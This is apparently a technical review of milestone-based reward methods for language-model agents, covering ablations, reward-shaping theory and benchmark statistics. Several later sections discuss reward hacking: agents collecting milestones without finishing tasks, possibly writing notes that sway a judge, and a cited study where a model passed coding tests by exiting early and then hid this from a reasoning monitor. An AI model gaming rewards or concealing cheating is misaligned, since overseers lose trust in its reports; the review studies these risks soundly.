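In the most useful ablation, Wang and colleagues, who developed BEACON, replaced the real milestones with five arbitrary positions in each attempt and kept the rest of the method. The table shows this and their other ablations for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones dropped | 82.8% | 68.3% |
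| Random cut points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Milestone credit only for the step that completes a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal milestone reward for every step in a completed segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Milestone credit without the credit for the final outcome | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |

With random cut points, the agent still gets frequent rewards and BEACON still compares attempts segment by segment, but the rewards no longer show where the agent made progress. On ALFWorld, the full method completed 117 of 128 test tasks and the random version completed 95. That 17-point gap is well above the margin of error of about 9 points, so frequent rewards and segment-by-segment comparison do not explain the gain by themselves. Both results come from the same experiment, so the comparison avoids the problem of BEACON's borrowed baselines.

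The random cut points carry a little information, because shorter attempts get a higher average reward per step. If the points are evenly spaced, a ten-step attempt has two-step segments and averages 0.975 per step, while a thirty-step attempt has six-step segments and averages 0.88. Failed attempts on ALFWorld usually run to the 30-step limit, so the random version mildly favours success, yet it did hardly better than GRPO.

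However, the comparison with random cut points shows only that milestones are better than an almost uninformative reward, not that they are better than other informative rewards, such as the credit that GRAFT derives from final outcomes.

Dropping half of the milestones put the score exactly halfway between the random version and the full method on ALFWorld, and a little more than halfway on WebShop. A gain that grows with the number of real milestones is hard to attribute to BEACON's other features, which were the same in each run. But missing information may not be the only cause of the drop. BEACON compares attempts by how many milestones they have reached, so if it drops different milestones in different attempts, the first remaining milestone could be picking up the egg in one attempt and heating it in another. BEACON would then be comparing two different parts of the task.

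### Which steps get the credit

When BEACON credited only the step that completed each milestone, it scored 81.2% on ALFWorld, about 8 points above GRPO and 10 below the full method. Crediting that step therefore seems to help, and giving some credit to the steps before it seems to help further. On WebShop, crediting the earlier steps made a larger difference, adding 13.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly each method concentrates credit on milestones, by dividing the average size of credit for steps that complete a milestone by the average for all other steps. The ratio was 2.36 for GiGPO, 1.37 for GRPO and 0.84 for BEACON. They conclude that concentrated credit penalises the steps that make milestones possible. A comparison of three methods that differ in many ways is weak evidence for this, but the 81.2% result supports it, since that version concentrates credit the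 most.

With equal rewards within each segment, BEACON scored 71.8% on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute this to equal rewards hiding the difference between critical and preparatory steps. A simpler explanation is that BEACON's formula subtracts the average reward per step from each step's reward. If every step in a completed segment gets a reward of 1, the average is also 1, so every step's segment-level credit is zero. BEACON then becomes GRPO, so it should score about the same, as it did.

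If the code follows this formula, the ablation doesn't test the effect of equal rewards, but it does give the paper its only GRPO baseline under BEACON's own test conditions. On ALFWorld, this baseline matches the borrowed score of 72.8%. On WebShop, it scores 64.1% rather than the borrowed 56.8%, which would cut BEACON's lead over GRPO from 18.8 points to 11.5.

Milestone credit alone gave only 23.4% on ALFWorld, so the milestones there supplement the final outcome but cannot replace it.

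### Copying an expert

BEACON's gain could also come simply from teaching the agent to follow an expert's route, which the milestones mark out. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate expert solutions to ALFWorld tasks. It scored 43%, compared with BEACON's 91.4%, so imitating expert solutions is not enough to explain the gain.

GRPO also beat imitation by about 30 points without any milestones, so most of the gap between imitation and BEACON probably comes from practice. Wang and colleagues also conclude that their agent found better strategies than the expert's, but beating imitation doesn't show this. A model that learns from perfect demonstrations can still fail often, because its first mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

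The imitation test also doesn't show how much the programmers' knowledge contributes. BEACON's agent never saw the expert solutions, but people did give it a set of rules for recognising progress. Nobody has given GRPO the same rules in another form, such as a bonus at the end of the attempt.

Training time complicates all of these comparisons. The BEACON agent reached 60% on ALFWorld by round 50 and the GRPO agent by round 120. Wang and colleagues stopped training after 150 rounds, whereas Qian and colleagues had to train GiGPO and GraphGPO for 300. At round 150, an ablated agent that is still learning slowly can have the same score as one that has stopped improving, so part of BEACON's advantage may be that it learns faster.

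The ablations also leave out ScienceWorld, where BEACON had its largest lead over GiGPO. That lead may come mostly from access to the environment's own subgoal reports. If so, it would be a good reason to use milestones but little evidence about whether BEACON's way of assigning credit helps.

### Milestones without outside knowledge

MileGPO is a cleaner test in some respects because it finds milestones in the agent's own attempts, without a teacher, critic or filtered data. Its ablation removes the refinements one after another. The first row below shows GraphGPO, which Qian and colleagues trained in the same way but without milestones.

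| Version | ALFWorld, unfamiliar households | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| With milestones of equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| With milestones weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| With reliability weights and checks for local progress (full MileGPO) | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The agent did slightly worse when it treated all milestones alike than when it had none. The difference on ALFWorld is only two or three tasks out of 134, too few to conclude that the milestones did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Weighting the milestones by reliability helped on WebShop but still left the agent just below GraphGPO on ALFWorld. On ALFWorld tasks in familiar households, all four versions scored between 95% and 96.5%.

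The reason is probably in how MileGPO calculates its bonus. The agent earns it by getting closer to a milestone, and moving away doesn't reduce it. The published settings appear to make every state on a successful route except the last a milestone. With equal weights, an agent that follows the route moves from one milestone to the next and never gets closer to a better one, so its bonus is zero. An agent that leaves the route also gets zero, so at any state on the route, only the penalty for moving toward a trap can distinguish good actions from bad ones.

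Qian and colleagues' replay of stored WebShop attempts fits this account. Weighting milestones and traps equally ranked the successful action higher in only 17.0% of the action pairs that GraphGPO had ranked equally, compared with 26.5% for reliability weights. If the calculation above is right, all of the 17.0% comes from the traps. The replay involved no new training, and Qian and colleagues present it as a description, not as evidence of cause.

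These results, like BEACON's results with random cut points, suggest that a milestone helps only if it separates attempts that are going well from those that are not. Calling a state a milestone just because a successful attempt passed through it helps very little.

Tuning could explain some of the gain from the full method. MileGPO gives its correction a weight of 0.2 on ALFWorld, where it drops milestones that fail the local checks, and a weight of 1 on WebShop, where it keeps them at half strength. GraphGPO has fewer settings to adjust. Each version also comes from a single training run.

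### What MiRA loses without its potential critic

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained MiRA without its potential critic, the model that scores progress, using outcome rewards only. The success rate levelled off near 35%, compared with 43% for the full method. Each curve in this comparison averages three trials. WebRL scored 35.1% with the same Gemma model, so the potential critic accounts for nearly all of MiRA's lead over WebRL.

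The researchers also measured how often an agent completes a task at least once in several tries. If milestones only made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, extra tries should have let the agent without milestones catch up. But at the end of training, MiRA was still 7.5 points ahead when each agent had eight tries, so its training probably enabled it to complete some tasks it couldn't do before.

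It is much less clear that the milestones were responsible, because removing the potential critic removes several things at once:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro's milestones and its judgement of every step
- a 12-billion-parameter model that had already learned from attempts at 1,237 tasks before the six phases began
- the filter that limited those first lessons to successful attempts of under 15 steps, without long repetitions
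- the rewards during the attempt, which also offset the effect of discounting

The filter might matter a lot. MiRA's clearest change in behaviour was that its agent got stuck less often. The critic's input includes the agent's past actions, so a long loop is unlike anything in the critic's initial training data, and the progress score may stop rising. Wang and colleagues say they chose the filter to encourage efficient routes. A critic could learn to favour such routes from clean attempts, without any milestones.

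The progress labels also depend less on the milestones than one might think. Compare the labels in their nine-step example with a label that simply measures how much of the attempt is over:

| Step | Milestone label | Share of the attempt completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over all nine steps, the two differ by 0.11 on average, so much of what the critic learns is how far along a short, successful attempt usually is at a given page. Milestones might still produce the gain, because they can show that an agent has done most of the work early. But the published ablation compares the potential critic with no such critic, so it cannot separate the effect of the milestones from the effect of learning typical progress at each page.

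Another experiment varied how MiRA used the milestones. The agent scored 30.9% with outcome rewards only. It scored 32.8% when Wang and colleagues trained a single critic on the combined outcome and milestone rewards, and 36.4% with two separate critics, as in MiRA. These runs used a different setting from the six-phase runs and cover only 165 tasks, so the differences are uncertain. But the results suggest that milestones helped much more when they didn't interfere with the estimate of success. The combined critic was worse at predicting which attempts would succeed than the critic trained on outcomes alone.

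MiRA's policy update also mattered. A version that kept the milestones but replaced the regression update with a KL update reached only about 33% by the sixth phase, slightly below the version with the regression update and no milestones. At least part of the full method's gain therefore depends on combining the milestones with the learning algorithm.

### Do generated subgoals track progress?

If milestones help, completing them should at least correlate with success. Wang and colleagues tested this on attempts by a Gemma 3 12B agent. For each attempt, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks for the four milestones and a label for whether the task succeeded.

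They first asked whether the attempts that completed every milestone were the ones that succeeded. Precision is the share of complete lists that ended in success, and recall is the share of successful attempts with a complete list. For Gemma, these were the 79% and 60% mentioned earlier, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, was 0.68. These figures fit 48 attempts with complete lists and 63 successes, with 38 attempts in both groups, though the real counts could be multiples of these. About two in five successful attempts therefore had an incomplete list, either because the agent took another route or because the checker made a mistake.

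The share of milestones completed predicted success better, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84. A randomly chosen successful attempt therefore had an 84% chance of having completed more milestones than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. The success rate also rose with every additional milestone. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.46. A moderate τ is not surprising, because an outcome with two possible values cannot line up perfectly with a score that has five.

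The results depend on which model does the task, even with the same milestones and checker:

| Agent | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Some of the rise in precision follows automatically from the higher success rate. Suppose that 60% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones complete every milestone. Precision is then 60% for an agent that succeeds on 20% of its tasks and 82% for one that succeeds on 43%, even though the milestones are equally good in both cases. The higher success rate cannot explain the rise in recall or AUROC. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote and checked the milestones, so its own attempts may follow the route they lay out more closely than another model's would.

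The number of milestones made less difference. For Gemma, the F1 score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 whether the list had three, four, five or six milestones. AUROC rose steadily, from 0.80 with three to 0.87 with six, partly because a longer list produces fewer ties between attempts. Wang and colleagues did not report results for agents trained with different numbers of milestones, so these figures do not show which number would produce the best agent.

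These statistics also describe whole attempts, whereas MiRA rewards single steps. A score could separate successful attempts from failed ones quite well and still be poor at identifying which click moved an attempt forward.

### Predicting success and causing it

Training on milestones is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at reaching them will also succeed more often. The statistics above cannot establish this, because an agent will tend to complete more milestones and succeed more often on easier tasks, even if the milestones contribute nothing.

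Here is an invented example. Half of the tasks are easy, and on these the agent succeeds 80% of the time and completes each of four milestones 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and the figures are 5% and 40%. Among tasks of the same difficulty, completing a milestone makes no difference to the chance of success. The statistics for this example are nearly the same as the ones for the real milestones:

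| Statistic | Milestones for the Gemma agent | Invented milestones with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The success rate in the example also rises with each additional milestone completed, from 5% with none to 77% with all four. Yet if training raised milestone completion on the hard tasks from 40% to 90%, the agent would still succeed on only 5% of them.

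Real milestones surely have some effect, since an agent cannot submit a forum post without first opening the form. But the last milestone is often almost the same as the task, such as identifying the grand total for a question about an invoice or submitting the post for a forum task. Completing it will predict success very well, but it gives the agent little help before the end. The earlier milestones need to be useful, and the published statistics do not separate them from the last one.

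The choice of agent may also have made the milestones look better than they are. According to a footnote to the validation results, the Gemma agent had been trained with MiRA. MiRA rewards an agent for completing these milestones on the way to success, so the agent has learned to succeed by routes that include them. An agent that had never received such rewards might find more routes that skip a milestone. In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues write that they used the validation to revise the prompt that generates the milestones until they found the best version. If they calculated the final statistics on the same attempts they used for these revisions, the results are probably somewhat too good.

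Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.91 is somewhat reassuring because MiRA had not trained that model. A more informative check would use the Gemma agent before its milestone training, when it mostly stalled at the first two milestones.

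## Whether rewarding milestones changes what the agent learns

Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns reward. An agent rewarded for milestones may learn to reach them in ways that don't complete the task. It may also learn to avoid a good route because that route skips a milestone.

This problem is older than language-model agents. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler version in which every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal makes the reward 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. The cyclist gains 1 each time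 it repeats this pair, so moving back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can estimate progress. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

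$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. It holds under these conditions:

- The potential depends on the state and not on the action that the agent takes there.
- The formula uses the same discount $\gamma$ as the agent's return.
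- The potential is zero in any state where an attempt ends.
- If $\gamma = 1$, every policy eventually reaches an end state, after which there is no more reward.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for tasks that end. If an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

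Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The last one is zero by the third condition, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions cannot change the state it starts from, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For this reason, as Klassen notes, the rule also preserves nearly optimal policies, which matters because no trained language-model agent is optimal.

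The third condition is easy to overlook. In an example from Grześ, the agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent prefers the state with no reward. Any state where an attempt stops counts as final, including one where the agent runs out of steps.

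Ng and colleagues also showed that any added reward that cannot be written as a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some task. A method that uses such a reward loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but it may still teach the right behaviour in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

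### A loop between two pages

Suppose that page A has a potential of 0.25 and page B has a potential of 0.5, and that an agent goes from A to B and back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra rewards are:

| Rule | A to B | B to A | One loop, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | +0.20 | −0.275 | −0.0475 |
| Without the $\gamma$ | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.025 |
| Without the $\gamma$, at a weight of 0.3 | +0.075 | −0.075 | +0.0075 |

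Under the correct rule, an agent that loops forever loses 0.25 in total, which is the potential of page A. Every other policy that starts there loses the same amount, so shaping doesn't change how looping compares with other policies. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes this as a guarantee that no cycle brings a net benefit.

Without the $\gamma$, looping yields a net positive reward because the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted more. Looping forever earns about 0.13, or 0.04 at a weight of 0.3. This example illustrates the rule and does not describe observed behaviour.

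### What the correct rule cannot do

Under the correct rule, the condition on final states means that if an attempt completes three of four milestones and then fails, the last step cancels all the reward for progress. The attempt then earns the same total as one that achieved nothing. BEACON and MiRA aim to reward a partial success more than a complete failure, which this rule does not allow.

The shaping reward can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning and similar methods, adding it has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner a good first guess, which it corrects with experience. Klassen says the ideal potential would be the true value of each state.

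Ng and colleagues tested a potential based on subgoals. Their agent had to cross a grid and pick up numbered flags in order, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the task. The agent learned substantially faster with this potential than without it.

GRPO has no value estimates, so shaping can't help by giving them a better starting point. If all eight attempts start from the same state, potential-based shaping lowers each attempt's return by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Developers who want milestones to change what GRPO learns have to give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

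### How MiRA departs from the theorem

MiRA adds $\alpha\,[P(s') - P(s)]$ to the reward, where $P$ is its learned progress score and $\alpha$ is 0.3, with no discount factor $\gamma$. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that the shaping "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion", although they had acknowledged in an earlier section that MiRA departs from classical shaping. In the November version, they write that the classical shaping theorem does not apply and that the extra reward can change the learned policy. The shaping formula and the 43.0% result are the same in both versions, so the correction concerns only the claim about the policy.

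The March version gave three reasons for its claim. The value critic learned only from real outcomes, the milestone reward was merely an addition, and the potential critic trained only on successful attempts. The March version argued that a milestone unrelated to success would lose its influence because the potential critic would be unable to fit it. That argument is weak because the progress label always rises to 1 in a successful attempt, whether or not the milestones mattered, and the potential critic trains on no failed attempts that could show a milestone is useless.

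Wang and colleagues now say the guarantee fails for two reasons, the missing $\gamma$ and the value critic. Under the correct shaping rule, the true value of each state changes from $V(s)$ to $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, and the shaping cancels out of the advantage. MiRA's value critic predicts only the final outcome, so the milestone reward stays in the policy's target. Putting the $\gamma$ back would therefore not restore the guarantee. MiRA also deliberately lets the progress label reach 1 at the end of an attempt, but the theorem requires the potential to be zero there.

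The missing $\gamma$ is probably the least important of these departures. The agent gains very little reward by looping, and the potential critic's input includes the agent's past actions, so a page's score may change when the agent revisits it.

A more realistic danger is that MiRA penalises a good shortcut. Suppose that an agent has to find the grand total of an invoice, and it can open the invoice from the customer's order without visiting the invoices section. The shortcut leads to success half the time but leaves the progress score at 0.25. The route on the milestone list succeeds 40% of the time and raises the score to 0.5. Leaving out terms that are the same for both, the one-step part of MiRA's target is:

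| Shaping weight $\alpha$ | Shortcut | Listed route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.485 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

With these invented numbers, the target favours the worse route once the weight exceeds 0.36. The other part of the target, which uses all the later rewards, would partly offset this whenever the shortcut succeeds.

### Results at different weights

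Wang and colleagues measured success on WebArena-Lite at five values of the weight:

| Shaping weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Tasks out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 51 |
| 0.1 | 31.5% | 52 |
| 0.3 | 36.4% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 28.5% | 47 |
| 0.8 | 25.5% | 42 |

They conclude that a large weight makes the agent overfit to milestones and complete fewer tasks. The results fit that explanation, since performance fell 10.9 points when the weight rose from 0.3 to 0.8, slightly more than the margin of error of about 10 points. But the agent trained with a weight of 0.8 was not clearly worse than the one trained without milestones.

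If the agent was chasing milestones, it should have completed more of them at a weight of 0.8 while succeeding less often, but the paper doesn't test this. A simpler possibility is that large rewards make the policy change too much in each update. At a weight of 0.8, a step that raises the progress score by 0.25 adds 0.2 to the reward, compared with 0.075 at a weight of 0.3.

The sweep also cannot show whether the best policy changed, because it measures what an agent learned in limited training. Under the correct rule, the theorem implies that no weight would change the best policy, since 0.8 times a potential is still a potential. A badly chosen weight could still slow learning, just as Wiewiora warns that badly chosen potentials can.

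The theorem also bears on the earlier comparison between a single critic for the combined reward (32.8% success) and two separate critics (36.4%). The single critic is closer to the theorem, which requires the value estimates to include the shaping. But its estimates no longer represent the chance of success, and they predicted the outcome less well (AUROC 0.70) than those of MiRA's value critic (0.81) or a critic trained without milestones (0.78). Since MiRA's reward already breaks the theorem's rule, it may be more useful to keep one estimate that milestones cannot distort. The difference in success is only six tasks, though.

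### Training on milestone credit alone

BEACON (Wang et al.) provides the clearest case of milestone credit going wrong. Trained without the outcome part of BEACON's advantage estimate, the agent completed 23.4% of ALFWorld tasks, far below plain GRPO, but 67.9% of WebShop tasks, still above GRPO.

They attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. On ALFWorld, an action can help the agent reach the next milestone and still lead to failure, and without the outcome part of the reward, nothing corrects this. On WebShop, each milestone is a page that brings the agent closer to the right product, so reaching milestones is nearly the same as completing the task.

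BEACON's formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose two attempts have each picked up the egg. One heats it eight steps later, reaching its second milestone. The other puts the egg down and picks it up again, which takes two steps. If the rule counts the second pick-up as a new milestone, BEACON compares these two segments, because it matches milestones by their order. The average reward per step is 0.841 for heating the egg and 0.975 for picking it up again, and the baseline is 0.908. The two pointless steps get credits of +0.042 and +0.092, while the eight steps that heated the egg get −0.067 on average.

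The BEACON paper does not report whether a repeated pick-up counts, or how many milestones the agent reached when it trained on segment credit alone. Without the milestone count, the 23.4% result could mean that the agent learned to collect milestones, reaching many but finishing few tasks, or that it simply learned badly and reached few milestones.

In the full method, the outcome part outweighs credits of this size as long as some attempts succeed. But it is zero when all eight attempts fail, so it can't outweigh the credits on the hardest tasks, where milestones should be most useful.

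MiRA and ADMIRE, the method for phone agents, are less prone to this problem. MiRA's agent loses reward when its progress score falls, and ADMIRE's agent has to complete the milestones in a fixed order.

### Fewer loops and more wrong answers

MiRA's agent gets stuck in 21% of attempts, down from 33% after SFT, and this 12-point fall matches the rise in its success rate. All other failures together therefore stayed at about 36% of attempts. The most common failure is now a wrong answer, which occurs in 31% of attempts.

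Wang and colleagues regard this as progress, since the agent at least reaches the end of the task. That is a reasonable view of the agent's abilities, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on the agent, because a wrong answer is harder to notice than a stuck agent. If every success and every wrong termination involves a submitted result, about two in five of the agent's submitted results are wrong.

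The milestones may not cause the agents' readiness to stop, since Wang and colleagues saw the same readiness in all the trained agents, including those that learned from outcomes alone. The potential critic could add to it, because its training labels rise to 1 over the last steps of successful attempts, so an agent might earn a reward for reaching a page that only resembles the end of one. Comparing the same model's wrong answers with and without the potential critic would show how much it contributes, but the paper reports only success rates for that ablation.

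### Milestones as a form of supervision

A process reward model scores the steps of an attempt as well as its result. This can help people oversee an agent by showing where an attempt failed. For example, a record of [1, 1, 0, 0] for the invoice task shows that the agent found the invoice but never opened it, which a reward of 0 does not show.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that supervising each step can also be more accurate. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a model trained on people's judgements of each step in mathematical solutions was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. However, they used the model to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solver to earn high scores from it, so the solver was not rewarded for exploiting the model's mistakes.

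Web agents now have similar models. Wang and colleagues describe Web-Shepherd (2025), which checks an agent's progress against a list of subgoals, and AgentPRM (2025), which scores both how likely an attempt is to succeed and how far each step advances it. They warn that agents can over-optimise for such learned scores. In the March version, they argued that MiRA avoids this problem because milestones are hard, verifiable checkpoints.

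That is true of the milestones but not of the reward, which comes from the potential critic's learned score. An agent can raise that score without reaching a milestone by finding a page that the critic misjudges. MiRA is a process reward model in this respect, and the November version compares it to one.

The agent also writes some of the evidence MiRA uses to judge it. Each action comes with a comment that describes the chosen page element, and the agent can add a note that cites information from the page. The potential critic reads the action history. The outcome judge reads it too, along with the task and the final page, and answers yes or no. A confident note about the wrong total could influence both. There is no evidence that MiRA's agent learned to do this, but the training would reward it.

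### How a lenient judge distorts training

The mistake that Wang and colleagues did observe was the outcome judge's leniency toward wrong answers from the right page. Such a mistake matters more when real successes are rare. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the judge accepts a share $f$ of failures, the share of rewarded attempts that are really failures is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

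| Real success rate | Judge accepts 1% of failures | Judge accepts 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 2% | 33% | 71% |

If an agent succeeds on 2% of attempts and its judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures, most of the rewards it learns from are for failures. Rewarding milestones can reduce this problem because more attempts reach an early milestone than finish the task. If 30% of attempts reach the first milestone, the same 5% error rate makes only about 10% of the rewards for that milestone false.

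When MiRA's judge accepts a wrong answer, the attempt goes into the store of successful attempts, from which the policy can learn again in later phases. The attempt also becomes training data for the potential critic, with a progress label that rises to 1 at the end. The critic would then reward other attempts for moving toward the same wrong answer.

Some of these false successes may have reached the test scores. Wang and colleagues report that relabelling attempts with the judge changes the overall success rate by one or two points, which suggests that the judge produced at least some of the scores. But their failure analysis used the benchmark's own rules. The 43% successes, 21% stuck attempts and 31% wrong answers add up to 95%, which leaves a plausible 5% for other failures.

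In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a more deliberate kind of exploitation. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to pass tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit early in a way that counted as a success. A second model caught many of these cases by reading the agent's reasoning. But when the researchers made that model's verdict part of the reward and trained for long enough, the agent kept cheating and stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Milestone rewards could fail in the same way if the judge relies on the agent's own account of its progress.

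In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a better one. As training continued, the better model's scores rose and then fell, while the imperfect model's scores kept rising. MiRA's success rate also rises and then falls as the weight on the progress score increases, though that experiment varied the weight, not the amount of training.

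### Reducing the risk

The simplest remedy is to fade out the milestone reward during training. The agent would use milestones to get started and then learn from the outcome alone, which is the original objective. Wang and colleagues propose this for MiRA but have not tested it. ADMIRE reduces its milestone weight from 0.3 to about 0.11 after 100 epochs and 0.04 after 200.

Fading out milestone rewards cannot correct a lenient outcome judge, because the judge's score is the only reward left at the end. Fading would therefore probably do little about MiRA's wrong answers. It can also fail on tasks where the agent still almost never succeeds. If the agent has learned to collect milestones on such a task, removing their reward leaves it with no signal for learning anything better.

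Developers can also choose evidence the agent cannot write itself, such as the environment's replies that BEACON's rules check. An agent might still exploit a badly written rule, as with the repeated pick-up, but a person can read the rule and fix it.

When no rule is available, developers can keep training the judge as the agent changes. This alone does not break the theorem, since Grześ notes that the potential may change during learning under mild conditions. MiRA already updates its potential critic in every phase, but only on attempts that the outcome judge accepted. To teach the critic which pages and notes it had scored too highly, developers would also have to train it on rejected attempts and use a different judge to check a sample of the accepted ones.

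## Experiments that would separate subgoals from other effects

An experiment can isolate the effect of subgoals by adding them and changing nothing else. A single change usually has a smaller effect than a whole package of changes, so the experiment also has to be large enough to detect it. Most published comparisons either change something else as well or are too small.

### How many tasks a test needs

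On WebArena-Lite, MiRA's 43.0% means 71 of 165 tasks, and WebRL's 35.1% means 58. If we treat these as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.430 \times 0.570}{165} + \frac{0.351 \times 0.649}{165}} \approx 0.054$$

The 7.9-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. On the full benchmark of 812 tasks, the gap between 30.4% and 24.0% is about 2.9 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 270 comparisons.

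A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each agent has to attempt this many tasks:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True success rates | Gap | Tasks per agent |
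|---|---|---|
| 35% and 50% | 15 points | 170 |
| 35% and 43% | 8 points | 580 |
| 35% and 40% | 5 points | 1,470 |
| 35% and 38% | 3 points | 4,040 |

With 165 tasks, a test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an 8-point gap. The observed gap also has to exceed about 10.5 points to count as significant, so every significant result would overstate a true gap of 8 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluation, cites work by Card and colleagues (2020) that found the same problem in language benchmarks.

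Tasks may also not be independent. WebArena's designers made its 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates with different details, so an agent that learns to handle one template can solve several tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests tool-using agents for harmful side effects, treats its 201 tasks as 47 independent units for this reason. If the difference between two agents' scores had a correlation of 0.3 across tasks from the same template, WebArena's 812 tasks would give about as much information as 475 independent ones. The correlation can also be negligible. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that program games, 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, but accounting for this widened the margins of error by only about 6%.

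### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents usually attempt the same tasks, so researchers can compare them on each one. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this for all its comparisons because it removes the variation in how hard the tasks are. Tasks that both agents solve, or that both fail, don't help to show which agent is better. If MiRA alone solves $b$ tasks and WebRL alone solves $c$, McNemar's test measures the gap in standard errors as

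$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $b - c$ is always 13, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the two agents disagree:

| Tasks on which they disagree | MiRA alone | WebRL alone | Standard errors | Tasks needed to detect an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (22%) | 25 | 12 | 2.1 | 270 |
| 49 (30%) | 31 | 18 | 1.9 | 360 |
| 79 (48%), as if independent | 46 | 33 | 1.5 | 580 |

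Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind report totals for each site, not results for each task, so outsiders cannot run this test. The researchers could run it from their logs without training anything.

The rate of disagreement is unlikely to be much below 22%, because two runs of the same agent often solve different tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 22% of the tasks.

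Setting the sampling temperature to zero should make a model's choices predictable, but it did not remove the variation between runs. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file for a piece of code, while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second run fixed the bug. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such differences to grow on longer tasks, which would make the problem worse for research on subgoals.

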